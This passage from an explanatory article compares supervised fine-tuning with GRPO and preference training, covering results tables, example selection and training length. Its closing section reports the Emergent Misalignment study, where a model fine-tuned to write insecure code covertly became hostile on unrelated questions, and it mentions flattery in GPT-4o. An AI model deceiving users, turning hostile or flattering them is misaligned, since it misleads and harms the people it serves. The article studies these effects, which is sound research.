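| SFT on all examples | 56.5% | 57.6% |
| GRPO on all examples | 58.3% | 59.5% |
| SFT on medium examples | 59.0% | 60.4% |
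| SFT on easy and medium examples | 59.4% | 61.1% |

Choosing the examples well was therefore enough to remove SFT's disadvantage in these tests. That choice relied on the model's own answers, which showed which questions were too hard for it. This partly supports the third explanation, that training should take account of what the model currently writes, but the model could still learn from answers it hadn't written. In a separate test on reasoning, SFT on the model's own correct answers did slightly worse on average than SFT on a larger model's.

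Lu and colleagues' account doesn't transfer directly to RLHF. A program that marks answers right or wrong often gives all eight the same reward, but a reward model gives different scores to almost any eight replies. GRPO also divides the differences by their standard deviation, so even tiny differences can produce full-sized updates. With a preference reward, few prompts would therefore drop out in the way the account requires. Tone also has no obvious equivalent of a hard example. A developer could leave out replies to which the model assigns very low probability, but those might have the style it most needs to learn.

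How well SFT generalises also depends on training time. According to *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026), models trained on long written-out reasoning got worse on new kinds of problem at first, then recovered and eventually did better than before training. A researcher who stopped early would wrongly conclude that SFT didn't generalise. But when Lin, Sang and colleagues trained models on bare answers, success with new commands rose and then collapsed, so neither stopping early nor training longer works for all data.

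The same work also reports that weaker models may copy the surface form of reasoning, such as its length, without learning the patterns that help on other subjects. If so, SFT taught these models the style of the examples more easily than the substance, much as Gudibande and colleagues found when small models imitated ChatGPT.

### When a narrow lesson spreads

Some SFT results seem to contradict the idea that imitation stays close to its examples. The best known is from *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), in which Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 coding tasks where the assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the resulting model gave harmful or hostile answers about a fifth of the time. This effect didn't appear when the training prompts said that the user wanted insecure code for a security class.

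The comparison suggests that the model learned more than a way of writing code. Writing code that deceives a user fits an assistant with bad intentions, while writing the same code for a class doesn't. SFT on the deceptive code apparently made the model more likely to take on that general character, which then showed in other subjects. The earlier experiments on warmth and cultural values fit this account, since in both, SFT changed more than its examples directly taught.

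So SFT can change a model's behaviour far beyond its training examples. The change here was unintended, and it was inconsistent because most answers to the selected questions remained acceptable. A developer who wants a style to spread needs it to appear nearly every time and without unwanted side effects. Preference training can also spread unwanted behaviour, as the flattery in GPT-4o showed. Betley and colleagues mainly compared kinds of SFT data, so their results don't show whether training on preference judgements about the same coding tasks would have changed the model's character more or less.
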